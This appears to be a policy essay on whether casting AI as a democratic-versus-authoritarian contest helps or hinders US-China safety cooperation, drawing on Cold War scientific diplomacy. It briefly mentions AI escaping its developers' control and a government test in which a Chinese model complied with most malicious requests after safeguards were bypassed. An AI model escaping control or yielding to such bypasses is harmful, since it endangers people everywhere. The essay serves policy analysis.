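# Democratic versus authoritarian AI: does the framing help or hinder international safety cooperation?

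## What the framing claims and what cooperation means

AI companies and Western governments often describe the development of advanced AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, above all China. This framing matters for safety because some of the dangers people expect from advanced AI would threaten people in every country, such as a system that escapes its developers' control or helps a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The two countries with the most advanced AI are the United States, a democracy, and China, an authoritarian state. People disagree about whether the framing helps or hinders the two countries in dealing with these dangers together.

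Both sides of the debate can cite events from September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson objected, warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Yet within two weeks the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

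The quarrel over words may have done no harm, or it may have kept the two governments from agreeing on more. We cannot tell which from this episode, partly because the framing combines several claims and partly because "cooperation" can mean anything from a co-authored paper to a cap on AI development checked by foreign inspectors.

### Three claims in one description

The framing contains three claims: that a country's political system affects how it will use AI, that democracies should therefore lead in developing it, and that democracies should coordinate with each other before they bring in authoritarian states. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

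Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that authoritarian rulers' reach has always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. The paper cites Xinjiang, where Chinese state security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a scale that human officers could not match. This argument concerns what a government would do with AI that works as intended. It has little bearing on accidents, since a model that nobody can control is dangerous whoever built it.

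Anthropic does add evidence of carelessness at Chinese labs. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common method of getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. But these findings describe companies at one moment, and Chinese labs could improve their testing without any change in China's political system.

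Anyone who concludes that democracies should lead must also believe that a lead is attainable, that it would last long enough to matter, and that the leaders would use it well. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, doubts that leads last, noting that the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. However, the leaderboard ranks chatbots by which answers users prefer, which is a poor guide to military or scientific strength, so these figures do not directly test Anthropic's claim. Bauschard (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *The Race to What?*, takes a position between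 the two. He�argues that democracies need enough AI capability to deter aggression, but that the grave danger Amodei sees in a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

The claim about order concerns diplomacy, and people who want democracies to lead can still reject it because they want talks with Beijing at once, in case a serious accident comes before any coalition is ready. Others might start with democracies for purely practical reasons, because allies already share intelligence and can more easily check each other's promises. Amodei himself wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. Anthropic likewise supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts, but holds that such engagement goes best when the United States has a large lead. Of the three claims, this one affects cooperation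 most directly, since it determines whether China takes part while others write the rules.

### Race framing and talk of dominance

Much of what people say about AI and China doesn't mention democracy. Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country will win, whatever its political system. As LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, reconstructs the usual argument, DeepSeek's r1 model showed that China could at least match the best American models. The conclusion is that the United States must race harder, because it cannot win without racing and losing would be disastrous. President Trump expressed the same idea in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins," ABC News reported.

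People who talk about national dominance want an advantage for one country, but they need not believe in a race with a finish line or a struggle between political systems. Trump, for example, issued a 2025 executive order on AI to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Chinese leaders use similar language. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping in 2018 urging China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

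Speakers freely mix these ways of talking. In one paper, Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and prefers to speak of an ongoing contest. Later in the paper, it calls the pursuit of AI leadership "in large part a race for compute", meaning computing power.

The differences still matter, because each description leaves room for a different bargain. Two countries in a race that fear only that the other will get there first could both gain by slowing down, if each could check on the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this kind of objection to a pause in a remark quoted in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A verified agreement would answer that objection, because it rests on a prediction about Chinese behaviour. Only a change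 of regime would answer an objection to one-party rule, although governments do make deals with regimes they detest. The choice of description also affects allies such as France and Japan, which are partners in a contest between political systems but competitors if the goal is American dominance.

### A ladder of cooperation

Safety cooperation means joint or coordinated action by rival states, or their experts, to reduce risks from AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement of shared intent in Seoul, and the American and British AI safety institutes collaborated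 when they ran a joint testing exercise.

The main forms of cooperation make a rough ladder, from those that cost a government little to those that would constrain it.

| Form of cooperation | What the two sides do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research | Scientists work on safety problems together | Contact between researchers, on topics that do not expose secrets |
| Joint statements | Scientists or governments sign one text on AI risk | Agreement on wording |
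| Incident warnings | Each side promptly tells the other about serious AI incidents | Willingness to admit failures, and a common idea of what counts as an incident |
| Common testing standards | Both sides test models for the same dangers, with the same thresholds | Agreement on methods and some disclosure of results |
| Verified limits | Both sides accept limits on AI development and let the other check | Inspections or monitoring, and real restraint |

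Cooperation does not get steadily harder from row to row, because the subject matters as much as the form. Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of rivals working together on AI safety: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They judged joint work on protocols and verification methods less risky than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know. Verification often means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, without uncovering anything new about the model. Testing whether a model can help make weapons, by contrast, can involve national secrets. So researching how to verify a limit is among the easier forms of cooperation between rivals, even though accepting a verified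 limit is the hardest.

Even verification research carries some risk. A rival who helps design a verification system could hide a backdoor in it and later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

Incident warnings are most useful when trust is low. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the argument that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation when mistrust is deep. A prompt message might prevent that if both sides know when to send one. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be, and who should receive what information. The September 2026 channel began without public answers to these questions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.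 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each government would give.

Diplomats also sort contacts by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II means talks between experts who do not speak for their governments. Track 1.5 adds officials who attend in a private capacity. Experts can explore ideas that officials cannot yet propose, but they cannot commit anyone to them.

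Cooperation between researchers and cooperation between governments can develop separately. By Bucknall and colleagues' account, China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data, while cooperation between the two governments stayed far more limited. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said the dialogue rests on mutual interest without mutual trust, and described the wider political relationship as a constant obstacle. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reaches a similar view from the Chinese side, arguing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. If they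 are right, a hostile description does not rule out cooperation, though it could still make it harder.

### How a description could change cooperation

There are at least five ways in which the framing could make a difference, and some of them could work in either direction.

- A leader who has called the rival an authoritarian menace may struggle to defend a deal with it at home, or may find it easier because nobody suspects softness. Public opinion supplies little pressure for a deal: in the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI, and Americans had no clear preference.
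- Shared political values can help democracies to form a coalition, with common standards and more bargaining power. They can also turn it into a bloc: The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Amodei essay as a vision of allied democracies that wall themselves off from autocracies with supply chains and export controls.
- Beijing may read talk of democratic leadership as a plan to hold China down and respond by pushing harder. Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma: steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind.
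- A line between political systems can settle the guest list before anyone has discussed the risks. If democracies followed Amodei's steps in order, Chinese companies would have no part in drafting the standards that Beijing would later have to consider.
- Fear of losing can push companies to release models before they have tested them properly, and governments to put off safety rules. Anthropic and Abiri both warn of this, but Anthropic's remedy is a wider American lead and Abiri's is stronger regulation.

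These effects may not be equal across all forms of cooperation. A government that suspects its rival of seeking permanent superiority still has good reason to want warning of an accident, but much less reason to accept a cap on its own development, because the cap might preserve the rival's lead.

### Words that arrive with policies

This is hard to judge mainly because the framing usually comes with calls for restrictions on China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, also asked Washington not to sell advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Anthropic's May paper likewise combined its case for democratic leadership with a call for tighter export controls, the US and allied rules that restrict such sales. Beijing may therefore be objecting to the description, the restrictions,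 or both.

Some of the responses suggest that Beijing objects to the restrictions. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, complained that Amodei's essay was "packed with containment provisions", an objection to the policies he wanted Washington to adopt. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, described Beijing's question: if the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting its access to the chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" That question would be just as awkward without the democratic framing. Bucknall and colleagues note that chip controls have affected cooperation on AI between the two governments.

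Ideas help to produce policies, so the framing can also affect cooperation through policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links American export controls to the idea that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. If the framing makes chip controls easier to pass, it is partly responsible for the damage they do to cooperation. But rivalry over Taiwan or trade can also produce both the hostile descriptions and the reluctance to cooperate.

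Some failures of cooperation have more mundane causes. The 2024 Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes that mainly to how the US side had staffed it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the meeting, to which the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

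Beijing's views are also hard to know. Abiri points out that China's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of rules. But a government that objects loudly in public to a phrase may be offended by it, or may hope to win a concession on chips.

The events of September 2026 combine these problems. The harsh exchange was between a company executive and Chinese officials and state media, while the agreement was between two governments, and Trump talked about winning, not democracy. Xiao recounts that the two leaders had decided in May, months before the essay appeared, to open an official dialogue on AI. Better evidence would come from cases in which words and actions diverge, such as a government that stops talking about democracy but keeps its chip controls, or scientists who keep working together while their governments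 denounce each other.

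## Scientific cooperation between rival systems in the Cold War, 1955 to 1991

During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together while their governments denounced each other's political systems. The denunciations extended to science. From the late 1940s, American propaganda praised American research as objective and international and caricatured Soviet research as nationalistic and obedient to the state, as the historian Audra Wolfe explained in Physics Today's *Author Q&A* (2019). Much of this propaganda rested on the belief that the United States uniquely represented freedom, according to The New Republic's *How the Cold War Defined Scientific Freedom*, and the CIA secretly paid for some of it.

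The framing of AI as democratic versus authoritarian has a close precedent in the Cold War. Each side considered the other's system illegitimate, and each could destroy the other, but they still cooperated on some shared dangers.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London a warning about hydrogen bombs that Albert Einstein had signed just before his death. The warning, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), asked readers to set aside their feelings about the "titanic struggle between Communism and anti-Communism" and to think of themselves as members of one species. The signatories promised to say nothing that would appeal to one group more than another. This neutrality was partly practical, because they believed that neither side could win a war any longer and that both therefore had the same interest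 in preventing one.

Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right for the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but he found only one from a communist country, Leopold Infeld of Poland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who also signed, described what followed in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001). The manifesto called for a conference of scientists, which the organisers planned to hold in New Delhi in December 1956. Russell cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In July 1957, scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. There were 22 of them. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants broadly agreed about the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control and the responsibilities of scientists, and they set up a permanent organisation.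 Rotblat thought it helped that most of them were physicists who already knew and trusted each other's work.

The later Pugwash conferences were an early form of Track II diplomacy, and scientists worried about AI have since modelled dialogues on them. The meetings were usually private, but participants still came under suspicion. Rotblat wrote that people in the West who discussed disarmament with Soviet scientists risked being called communists or dupes. According to a review from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, some critics described Pugwash as a communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism.

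The suspicion had some basis. In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world disarmament congress in Moscow and wanted Pugwash to send delegates. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked the organising committee to do so. Rotblat opposed the request because he thought the congress was a propaganda exercise that would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Afterwards Topchiev privately thanked Rotblat for defeating it. Topchiev was a party member, but he valued Pugwash as a channel and knew that it depended on Western trust.

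Poole (2020), in a review of *Freedom's Laboratory*, recounts Wolfe's finding that Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the founders of Pugwash, fully supported the US government's use of the conferences for back-channel diplomacy. Rabinowitch was a committed anti-communist who opposed colleagues, led by the chemist Linus Pauling, who wanted to take up Soviet proposals for test bans and disarmament. His firm belief in the contest between political systems affected what he was willing to discuss at the conferences, but it did not stop him from talking to the other side.

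### The Geneva experts and the 1963 test ban

Governments gave scientists an official role in the summer of 1958, when eight countries, four from each bloc, sent experts to Geneva to assess whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. The experts agreed on a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, backed by inspections of suspicious events. They thought this network could reliably identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had already announced a halt to Soviet tests that spring. The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests and negotiate a treaty.

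The technical agreement soon broke down. Data from American underground tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed, and Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using this as an excuse for more inspections. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who worked on arms control in the 1980s, describes the dispute. American opponents of a ban claimed that the Soviets could make an underground explosion look 300 times smaller by setting it off in a huge, deep cavern, a claim the three physicists consider exaggerated. Soviet officials feared the large number of inspections that Washington wanted on their territory.

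The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, ending a moratorium that had begun in 1958. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation between great powers, classifies the moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

Khrushchev had twice demanded that Western forces leave Berlin, and in October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Yet in August 1963 the two countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It left out underground tests, on which the experts and their governments had never agreed.

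The Kennedy administration's public language in 1963 was both hostile and conciliatory. In a speech that June, President Kennedy called communism "profoundly repugnant" but also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. His officials then promoted the test ban treaty by emphasizing American strength. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests it allowed. McNamara privately told the West German chancellor that both countries should continue to expand their forces.

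Tough talk can therefore help a government get an agreement accepted at home and by its allies. But the Kennedy administration also promised to continue the military build-up, and later administrations kept modernising the arsenal partly to get agreements accepted.

### Nuclear locks and smallpox

Permissive action links are locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Kennedy's government wanted them for American weapons in allied countries in Europe. Documents described by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, mention the fear of an ally seizing a weapon or of "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In the early 1960s, the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing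 accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets.

This was among the least demanding forms of cooperation possible between enemies. The United States made the transfer because a safer Soviet arsenal made Americans safer, and it did not need to verify any Soviet promise. Even so, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier engagement between American and Soviet experts with making the transfer work. It adds that a lack of such engagement impeded similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, although circumstances were otherwise favourable.

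Smallpox eradication required much more joint work and was further removed from the military balance. Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to the World Health Organization in 1958. Progress was slow until 1967, when the organisation began an intensified programme under D. A. Henderson, an American. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and many of the field staff. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

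Both countries wanted smallpox gone, and neither had to limit its own armed forces to achieve this. This is encouraging for cooperation against threats that harm everyone. However, the Soviet Union made a real contribution to eradication while also betraying its purpose. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, later revealed that it had developed smallpox as a weapon.

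### The Sakharov boycott and a new channel

The 1980s come closest to a test of whether hostile descriptions of a rival prevent cooperation, because severe repression, harsh speeches, joint research and a major treaty all occurred within a few years.

By then American and Soviet scientists had been in regular contact for two decades. A 1958 exchange agreement between the governments included a Soviet-initiated provision for the two national academies of sciences to work out their own programme, according to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004). Doel (2025), *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, traces the programme's growth from about 20 visits a year to hundreds. American politicians and journalists regularly asked whether the Soviets were taking knowledge and giving nothing back. The Soviets were guarded too. An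 American geologist wrote that they "froze up" when the American side proposed research on cold climates in 1959, which would have taken visitors near Soviet military sites.

In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and the country's best-known dissident, from Moscow to the closed city of Gorky. The council of the US National Academy of Sciences voted in protest to suspend all joint symposia, seminars, workshops and new initiatives with its Soviet counterpart for six months, according to the news item *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. A US congressional hearing record lists a bill to limit scientific exchanges in response to Sakharov's treatment.

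The US government was discouraging contact with the Soviet Union because of its invasion of Afghanistan, but a group of American climate researchers had already accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia. Their leader, John Imbrie, asked colleagues whether they should go, and they disagreed. One wanted to make a small personal protest against Soviet actions, while another was more frightened by anti-Soviet propaganda at home. Doel reports that four of them went.

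Moral objections to the Soviet political system lay behind the boycott, which prevented some scientific meetings. In that sense, the character of the regime did hinder cooperation. But the scientists were responding to the exile of a colleague and the invasion of a country, and both would have angered them without any speeches about the Soviet system.

In May 1980 the same academy created a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, headed by the physicist Marvin Goldberger. According to the National Academies, the committee was to talk to Soviet scientists when the two governments were not discussing these issues. In June, only months after suspending joint meetings, the academy proposed such talks in Moscow.

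In December 1980 the Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks with the Americans, according to a secret Soviet file translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The Soviet academy had told the party leadership that the Americans saw the talks partly as a way to restore the contacts they had broken off. The Secretariat instructed the academy to clear the delegation's members and instructions with the Foreign Ministry, then submit them for approval.

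Soviet participants were therefore less independent than the word "unofficial" suggests. That limited what they could say, but it also meant senior officials knew about the talks and had a stake in them. The Secretariat sent its decision to the foreign and defence ministers, among others.

### From the "evil empire" to a missile treaty

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, convinced that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. According to von Hippel and colleagues, tensions were higher than at any time since 1962. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for space-based defences against nuclear missiles.

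This hostility also led to some contacts between the two sides. The administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war provoked a mass movement in the United States for a freeze on nuclear weapons. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982, and pressure from the movement led the administration to negotiate with the Soviet Union sooner than it had intended. After the missile defence announcement, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov founded a committee of scientists to widen contact with American colleagues. The committee asked in an open letter whether American scientists still opposed missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns on arms control, replied that it did, and the two groups began visiting each other.

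These visits let scientists on both sides work out proposals before either government wanted them. Roald Sagdeev, Velikhov's deputy and later successor, led studies that advised the Soviet leadership against copying Reagan's programme and recommended cheaper ways of defeating it. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, already knew Velikhov and made him a close adviser.

For a time Gorbachev insisted that any missile agreement must also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative. He dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles in February 1987, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The scientists' advice may have helped persuade him, since a defence the Soviets could defeat cheaply was less of a threat. But Gorbachev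 also faced a weak economy and wanted to protect his reform programme, and we cannot tell from the sequence of events how much each factor mattered.

Between Reagan's "evil empire" speech and the treaty four years later, Gorbachev came to power and Reagan changed his own language, so the treaty doesn't show that the speech did no harm. In January 1984 Reagan gave a speech that stressed what ordinary Americans and Soviets had in common, and in 1985 he and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said that the phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. He continued to criticise the Soviet system, however. In June 1987, six months before the treaty, he gave a speech in Berlin in which he told Gorbachev to tear down the wall.

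The 1980s show that a government can criticise a rival's political system and still sign a treaty with it. But Reagan had largely given up his harshest language by the time of the treaty, which leaves open whether the treaty would have been possible if he had kept using it.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, as the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* noted the following July.

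Scientists set out to answer that objection. Velikhov had told a conference in Copenhagen that they could organise their own laboratory to detect explosions, saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov did need government approval for this, and spent a weekend seeking it before he signed the agreement on behalf of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

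The agreement provided for three stations in each country. A team from American universities established the first on 9 July 1986, near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, according to the scientific report *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) shows that by November the group planned to install high-frequency instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, able to detect explosions of only a few tons. The group put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

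On the day the first station began work, the party leadership in Moscow formally backed the project. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) put Velikhov in charge and ordered the propaganda department to promote the initiative with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. One participating American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science, but that the team could still do valuable experiments. Both could be true, because publicity does not change a seismometer's readings.

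The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reported that the US government was openly sceptical of the work but did not try to stop it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised it. Officials would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device for measuring large explosions. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX to verify an older treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Soviet side did not accept, and its seismologists reached Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

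The project had its clearest early effect in Congress. NRDC reported that key moderates in the House of Representatives saw it as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. On 8 August 1986 the House voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, its first vote for a binding moratorium. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure shortly before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland that October. Congress did not force a halt to American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

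Official cooperation followed, including the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the seismic project by Amramina and Pilipenko, gives the scientists much of the credit for getting the official talks moving, partly because they helped to show that American accusations of Soviet cheating on the 150-kiloton limit were mistaken. That may be too much credit, since Gorbachev's government wanted progress anyway. Still, the scientists had put instruments beside a secret Soviet site while officials in Washington were calling a ban unverifiable, which weakened one of the main arguments against a treaty.

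### Scientists, leaders and interests

Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that international networks of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, summarises its main cases as the atmospheric test ban, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and Gorbachev's foreign policy. Evangelista argues against the view that Reagan's hard line and military spending forced Moscow to give way.

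Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* suggests that ideas from Pugwash could reach the leadership in fewer steps in Moscow than in Washington. The Soviet Union had no independent peace movement that could affect policy, but a few senior scientists had access to the leadership, as long as they kept its favour, and they listened closely to Western colleagues. This channel was fragile because it depended on who was in charge, and Velikhov, for example, was much more useful after his friend became leader.

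In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) puts more weight on ideas from an American "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about how a problem works. No one had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories and models to judge how one might start and how to prevent it. The American experts supplied these, and in time both governments came to share their understanding of arms control. This account explains how rivals could develop compatible goals without liking each other any better.

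Cameron explains the 1963 treaty mainly by the two superpowers' interests. The Soviet Union feared that West Germany would build nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want that either. A ban on atmospheric tests made it much harder for any new country to develop a bomb. After the failure in Cuba, Khrushchev gave up confrontation over Berlin, and the two governments could reach an understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. Cameron also sees the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain between two superpowers that both stood to lose if more countries had the bomb.

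These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Shared interests can explain why the two governments wanted a test ban in 1963 and not in 1961, and the influence of experts can explain why the ban covered tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The accounts do conflict over the 1980s. If Gorbachev would have pursued disarmament anyway, Velikhov and Sagdeev mainly helped him do it well, but they may have changed what he wanted by persuading him that missile defences were no great threat.

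The records may never settle whether Pugwash influenced policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, point out that many of the relevant documents remain secret and that informal channels are inherently hard to assess. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. Participants' memoirs also call for some caution, because Rotblat and the three physicists who wrote about the 1980s had given years to this work and had a motive to think it mattered.

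A different problem, according to Wolfe, is that scientific cooperation was itself part of the contest between systems. American officials promoted "free science" because it made the United States look better than the Soviet Union. According to Poole, Soviet dissidents complained that tactful foreign delegations were helping Moscow hide its abuses. Some of these dissident scientists were important in the last years of the Cold War, and Wolfe gives scientific diplomacy a small share of the credit for the Soviet Union's fall. Any Soviet official who suspected that exchanges would weaken the regime was therefore partly right.

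None of these historians treats official rhetoric as the main cause of success or failure. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours American military restraint, notes in a brief that governments reached many nuclear agreements during periods of intense distrust. Milder language might still have brought some agreements sooner, but we cannot test this with only one Cold War to study.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

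Nuclear explosions can be detected from far away. In September 1979, a seismic array in Norway recorded a test in Kazakhstan with an estimated yield of only half a kiloton (cited in von Hippel et al.). Training an AI model produces no signal as distinctive. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outside observer cannot tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

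This difference is real but easy to overstate, because nuclear weapons were often hard to verify too. The 1987 missile treaty did not require either side to destroy its warheads, because officials judged that checking would be too intrusive. American negotiators also refused to discuss limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that nobody could distinguish them from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. In July 1989 Cochran and Velikhov tested this claim on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, and a Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead 70 metres away. Whether a weapon counted as verifiable depended partly on how much work scientists had done on the problem, and AI verification is at a much earlier stage.

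A second difference is ownership. Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so a few officials could decide to share a lock or open a test site. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and their safety methods may be trade secrets. But commerce has also brought the two sides closer. Cold War scientists had to search library shelves for possible collaborators and wait months for a reply. Microsoft, by contrast, opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a neural network design that greatly advanced the field, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. American and Chinese researchers start with far more contact than the founders of Pugwash had, and therefore have more to lose.

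Joint safety work carries a greater risk of advancing capabilities in AI than in nuclear weapons, because many AI safety methods are dual-use. A permissive action link does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives three examples of dual-use methods in AI. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make it follow American values or Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also help train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of advanced chips.

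Even a pure safety device can have this problem. American officials decided against sharing their locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan because they feared better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND worries that safer AI might likewise encourage China's armed forces to rely on it sooner. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods eventually, but RAND thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, where Chinese regulators already have experience that Americans could learn from.

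The two cases also differ in what each side hopes to gain. The 1955 manifesto could appeal to both blocs because its signatories thought nobody could win a nuclear war. Governments took longer to accept this and never stopped looking for an advantage, but by 1963 Kennedy had realised that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Many supporters of the democratic framing, by contrast, believe one side can still gain a decisive lead in AI. As long as leaders believe that, they have less reason to accept limits than Kennedy and Khrushchev had. They could still share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from others, as the superpowers did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

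Recent history is another reason for caution. American scientists argued about cutting off Soviet colleagues in 1980, but the exchanges survived, and many participants remember the following decade as a golden age. Doel attributes this partly to the trust and working habits that scientists had built over the previous two decades. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, collaboration deteriorated quickly despite decades of such ties, and this time the advocates of a boycott prevailed. Doel suggests that scientists now have less to gain from Russian partners, because global networks give them data they once had to get through exchanges.

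## From an AI arms race to an alliance of democracies, 2013 to 2022

Before governments were competing much over AI, researchers worried that competition would make it less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model contains no countries or political systems, but it is still a good starting point because supporters and critics of the democratic framing rely on different parts of it.

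### A race between two teams

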